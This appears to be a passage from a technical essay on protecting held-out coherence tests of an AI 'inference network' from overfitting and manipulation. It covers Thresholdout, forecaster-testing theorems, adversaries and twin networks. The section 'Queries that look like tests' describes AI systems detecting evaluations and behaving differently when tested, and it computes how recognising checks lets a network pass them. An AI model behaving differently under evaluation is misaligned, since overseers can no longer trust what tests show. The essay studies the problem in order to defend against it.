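*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a counting argument that limits the chance of a misleading result when the tester draws the questions at random. Ten pass-or-fail results can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different records, so they can lead the developer to at most 1,024 different networks. If a randomly drawn test has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result for every network fixed in advance, the chance for the network the developer ends up with is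 at most 1,024 times larger, or about one in a thousand.

The limit is much tighter when failures are rare, because a developer who expects to pass learns little from passing. A hundred tests with at most two failures allow only about 5,000 different records of passes and failures, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ if any combination is possible, so the one-in-a-million chance rises to at most 0.5%. Capping the number of failures a developer may see is therefore more useful than capping the number of tests.

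### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a program, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst reuse a holdout set, meaning data kept apart for testing. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the holdout set only through the program. For each quantity the analyst wants to check, such as the accuracy of a classifier, Thresholdout works as follows:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
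2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with some noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise ensures that no single example in the holdout set has much effect on the answers, a property called differential privacy. This stops the analyst from gradually fitting the classifier to the quirks of the holdout set.

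Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a label unrelated to them. An analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the best 500. It scored above 63% on both sets, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. When the analyst repeated the same steps with Thresholdout, the overfitting essentially disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, and the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

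The guarantee is that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen margin of the true value, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number that use up the budget must grow more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticizes this second limit and proposes a method that handles a wider class of hypotheses. The constants in the proof are also large, so with 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 17 million holdout examples. The experiment used 10,000 because Dwork and colleagues chose less cautious settings than the proof needs.

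In coherence tests, Thresholdout could protect the questions in a family but not the rule behind them. A tester could keep thousands of conditional questions private and show developers only Thresholdout's answers. A held-out family has no training score to compare with, but Dwork and colleagues note that any other estimate can take the place of that score. For example, a developer could predict an average violation of 0.03 and learn only whether that was about right.

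Adding noise to the scores would prevent developers from fitting a network to the particular questions in the held-out test. But noise can't hide which law a test is about. If the score shows that the network does badly on conditional questions, developers can write a million new ones and train on them. The guarantee against overfitting also assumes that the held-out examples are independent draws from one distribution, and a handful of known laws is not such a sample.

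### Training against more checks

Paleka and colleagues suggest two methods for future work. One is to use an adversary, a second AI system that looks for checks the network is likely to fail. The other is to sample many kinds of check at random during training.

Training on sampled rules or against an adversary should make a network more coherent, but either method leaves fewer held-out tests. Sampling enough rules can leave no independent law of probability to hold out, and an adversary uses up unusual subjects and wordings as well.

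Suppose a network contradicts itself on one in 10,000 sets of questions. A tester who draws 1,000 sets at random has about a 10% chance of finding a contradiction. If an adversary can make contradictions 100 times as common among the sets it generates, 1,000 of them will almost certainly include one. But if training has already used this adversary, the network will have learned to avoid the contradictions it tends to find. Searching with it again would probably find nothing, even if other contradictions remained. A separate adversary, used only for testing, would be more informative, though two adversaries built from similar models may miss the same contradictions.

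Wider training may improve accuracy enough to justify losing the tests if there is an outside anchor, but otherwise the developer may give up good tests for very little gain in accuracy.

### Forecasters who know the test

Economists and statisticians have studied a related problem in which someone who knows nothing about the future wants to pass as an expert. In *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009), a forecaster called Bob announces a theory, which gives the probability of the next outcome after any possible history. A tester called Alice has decided in advance which sequences of outcomes would lead her to reject each theory. Her test should rarely reject the true theory, whatever that is. Bob can manipulate the test if he has a way of picking a theory at random that makes him likely to pass whatever happens.

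Some tests are very easy to manipulate. Suppose Alice requires Bob's average forecast of rain to match the share of days on which it rains. Bob can forecast 100% after every rainy day and 0% after every dry one. His forecasts repeat the weather one day late, so if it rains on 30 of 100 days, they average between 29% and 31%. He passes in any climate without knowing anything about the next day's weather. A full calibration test would catch this, because it checks how often it rains when he forecasts 100%. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that Bob can pass that test too, by choosing his forecasts partly at random.

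Alvaro Sandroni extended this in 2003 to all tests in a general class. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) summarizes his result: if a fully informed expert is likely to pass, so is an uninformed one who plans his forecasts strategically, whatever the outcomes. We can see why by treating the test as a game between Bob and nature. If Bob knew nature's probabilities, he could announce them and would probably pass, so he has a good reply to each of nature's strategies. Under certain conditions, the minimax theorem of game theory then implies that a single randomized strategy does almost as well against all of them.

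Later results extend this to prequential tests, which use only the outcomes and the forecasts Bob actually made. Drawing the test at random doesn't help Alice if Bob knows the odds, but he can't manipulate all such tests at once, so it matters whether he knows what to expect. Pomatto (2021) confirms that many tests of interest can't be used to distinguish experts from strategic forecasters. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that Bob can't manipulate, but it requires his whole theory, including what he would have forecast after events that never happened. They prove that he would fail on some sequences of outcomes, but don't claim that he is likely to fail.

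In these theorems, Bob can use unlimited computing power. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a fast test and a way of generating outcomes. An uninformed forecaster can fool the test on those outcomes only if they can solve computationally hard problems. A 2006 version identifies these problems as PSPACE-hard, and most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists for such problems. A forecaster with realistic computing power therefore can't always fool this test.

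A sound forecaster must pass coherence tests too, but they use no outcomes, so they are easier to pass without knowledge of the world. A network that models every basic statement as an independent coin flip, and computes all other probabilities from that, is perfectly coherent but has no information about the world. It can pass without randomizing and without information about which laws the tester will check. Keeping the held-out families secret can therefore help expose a network that learned its rules one by one, but not one whose answers all fit a false joint distribution.

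The theorems also assume that Bob wants to pass. An inference network can pass without that aim, because training against a test can adjust it until it does. Computational limits carry over to networks only partly. Computing the probability of a long logical formula can be extremely hard even when every basic statement is a coin flip, so an ignorant network could fail a demanding coherence test. But an honest network also has limited computing power and might fail for the same reason.

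Tests that do use outcomes should measure accuracy as well as calibration. If it rains on 30% of days at random, Bob gets a Brier score of 0.42 by repeating yesterday's weather. Always saying 30% would score 0.21, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. A network that has to answer before it sees any of the outcomes can't use Bob's method. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcomes, which an informed expert should accept and an uninformed one should refuse. That works only for forecasters who care about being paid.

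### Queries that look like tests

A held-out test can also fail if the network handles test queries differently from ordinary ones, which can happen without any intent to deceive. If the consistency loss covered only short, tidy statements, the network may be coherent on those but contradict itself on the long, messy queries that people send.

A network might also deliberately behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues point to recent evidence that AI systems can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, including an experiment on reasoning models by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025). They add that some systems may be able to detect training, citing Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), who found that language models can recognize dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. These results come from general language models, so they don't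 establish that an inference network would do the same.

A network can pass a coherence test even if it doesn't recognize every check as a test. Suppose it contradicts itself on 20% of the question sets it treats as ordinary use, and never on those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes none of the checks, its chance of passing all 50 in a test is about one in 70,000. That chance rises to 36% if it recognizes 90% of them, and to 90% if it recognizes 99%.

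The Scientist AI's design removes one clue that a test is under way. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it can't detect that a statement and its negation have arrived one after the other. But a single query can look unusual. Paleka and colleagues' example asks whether SpaceX will reach a certain value, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. To avoid such questions, they had a language model rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and used the best 200 for each check.

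The guardrail's queries also have a distinctive form, because each concerns how releasing a particular answer would change the probability of harm. A network could be coherent on weather questions and distorted on these, so tests should include queries of the same form. Testers could also take real queries from deployment and separately query the network about the negation or another related statement. Such tests would be much harder to recognize, but they at least double the computation for each query tested and may require access to private data.

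### Practices and their costs

Some of the possible safeguards have been through experiments, while others only follow from the arguments above.

| Practice | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the held-out families and the tolerance in advance, and report every network tested | Developers can't use those rules to improve the network | Partly tried: Dragonevskiy kept transitivity out of both training and selection |
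| Limit access to the test with noise and a budget | Needs many questions and doesn't hide the rule | Tried on simulated classification data; its use for coherence tests is inferred |
| Keep a separate adversary for testing | A second system that training can't use | Inferred from Paleka and colleagues' proposal for training |
| Take test queries from real use | More computation, and possible privacy problems | Inferred |
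| Train a twin network without one consistency term | At least one more training run | Inferred |
| Score forecasts on resolved outcomes | Waiting, and few cases of rare harms | Tried by Paleka and colleagues and by Chandak and colleagues |

A twin network lets the developer train broadly and still have a good test. The developer trains the main network with every consistency term, and the twin with the same data and settings but without, say, the terms for the two conditional checks. Suppose the average violation on conditional questions is 0.060 without any consistency training and 0.004 for the main network. If the twin scores 0.010, it has achieved about 90% of the main network's improvement without direct training on the rule, which suggests that the method teaches general coherence. If it scores 0.055, nearly all of the main network's improvement came from the omitted terms.

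The comparison is informative only if the omitted rule doesn't follow from the remaining ones. Since training runs differ by chance, the developer would also need several pairs of networks, which could be very expensive. Smaller twins would cost less, but the developer would have to assume the result also holds for the full-sized network. Either way, the comparison is evidence about the training method, and the main network may still differ from its twin. The comparison also can't reveal a coherent distortion that both networks share.

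Checking answers against resolved outcomes can reveal such a distortion. Paleka and colleagues scored their forecasters on 242 market questions and 1,000 news questions. An AI system with web access determined the outcomes of the news questions, with an error rate below 5%. The researchers warn that a stronger model can score worse simply because its training data ended earlier.

Predictions of serious harm are much harder to score. Suppose a network gives a probability of one in 10,000 to events that happen once in 1,000 cases. A tester would need about 3,000 resolved cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one such event. Some harms are also so serious that nobody would want to wait for one to happen.

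A test against real outcomes also wears out if developers use it to choose between networks, and the calculation for 20 networks applies to it too. But new events happen every day, so testers can replace the questions they have used.
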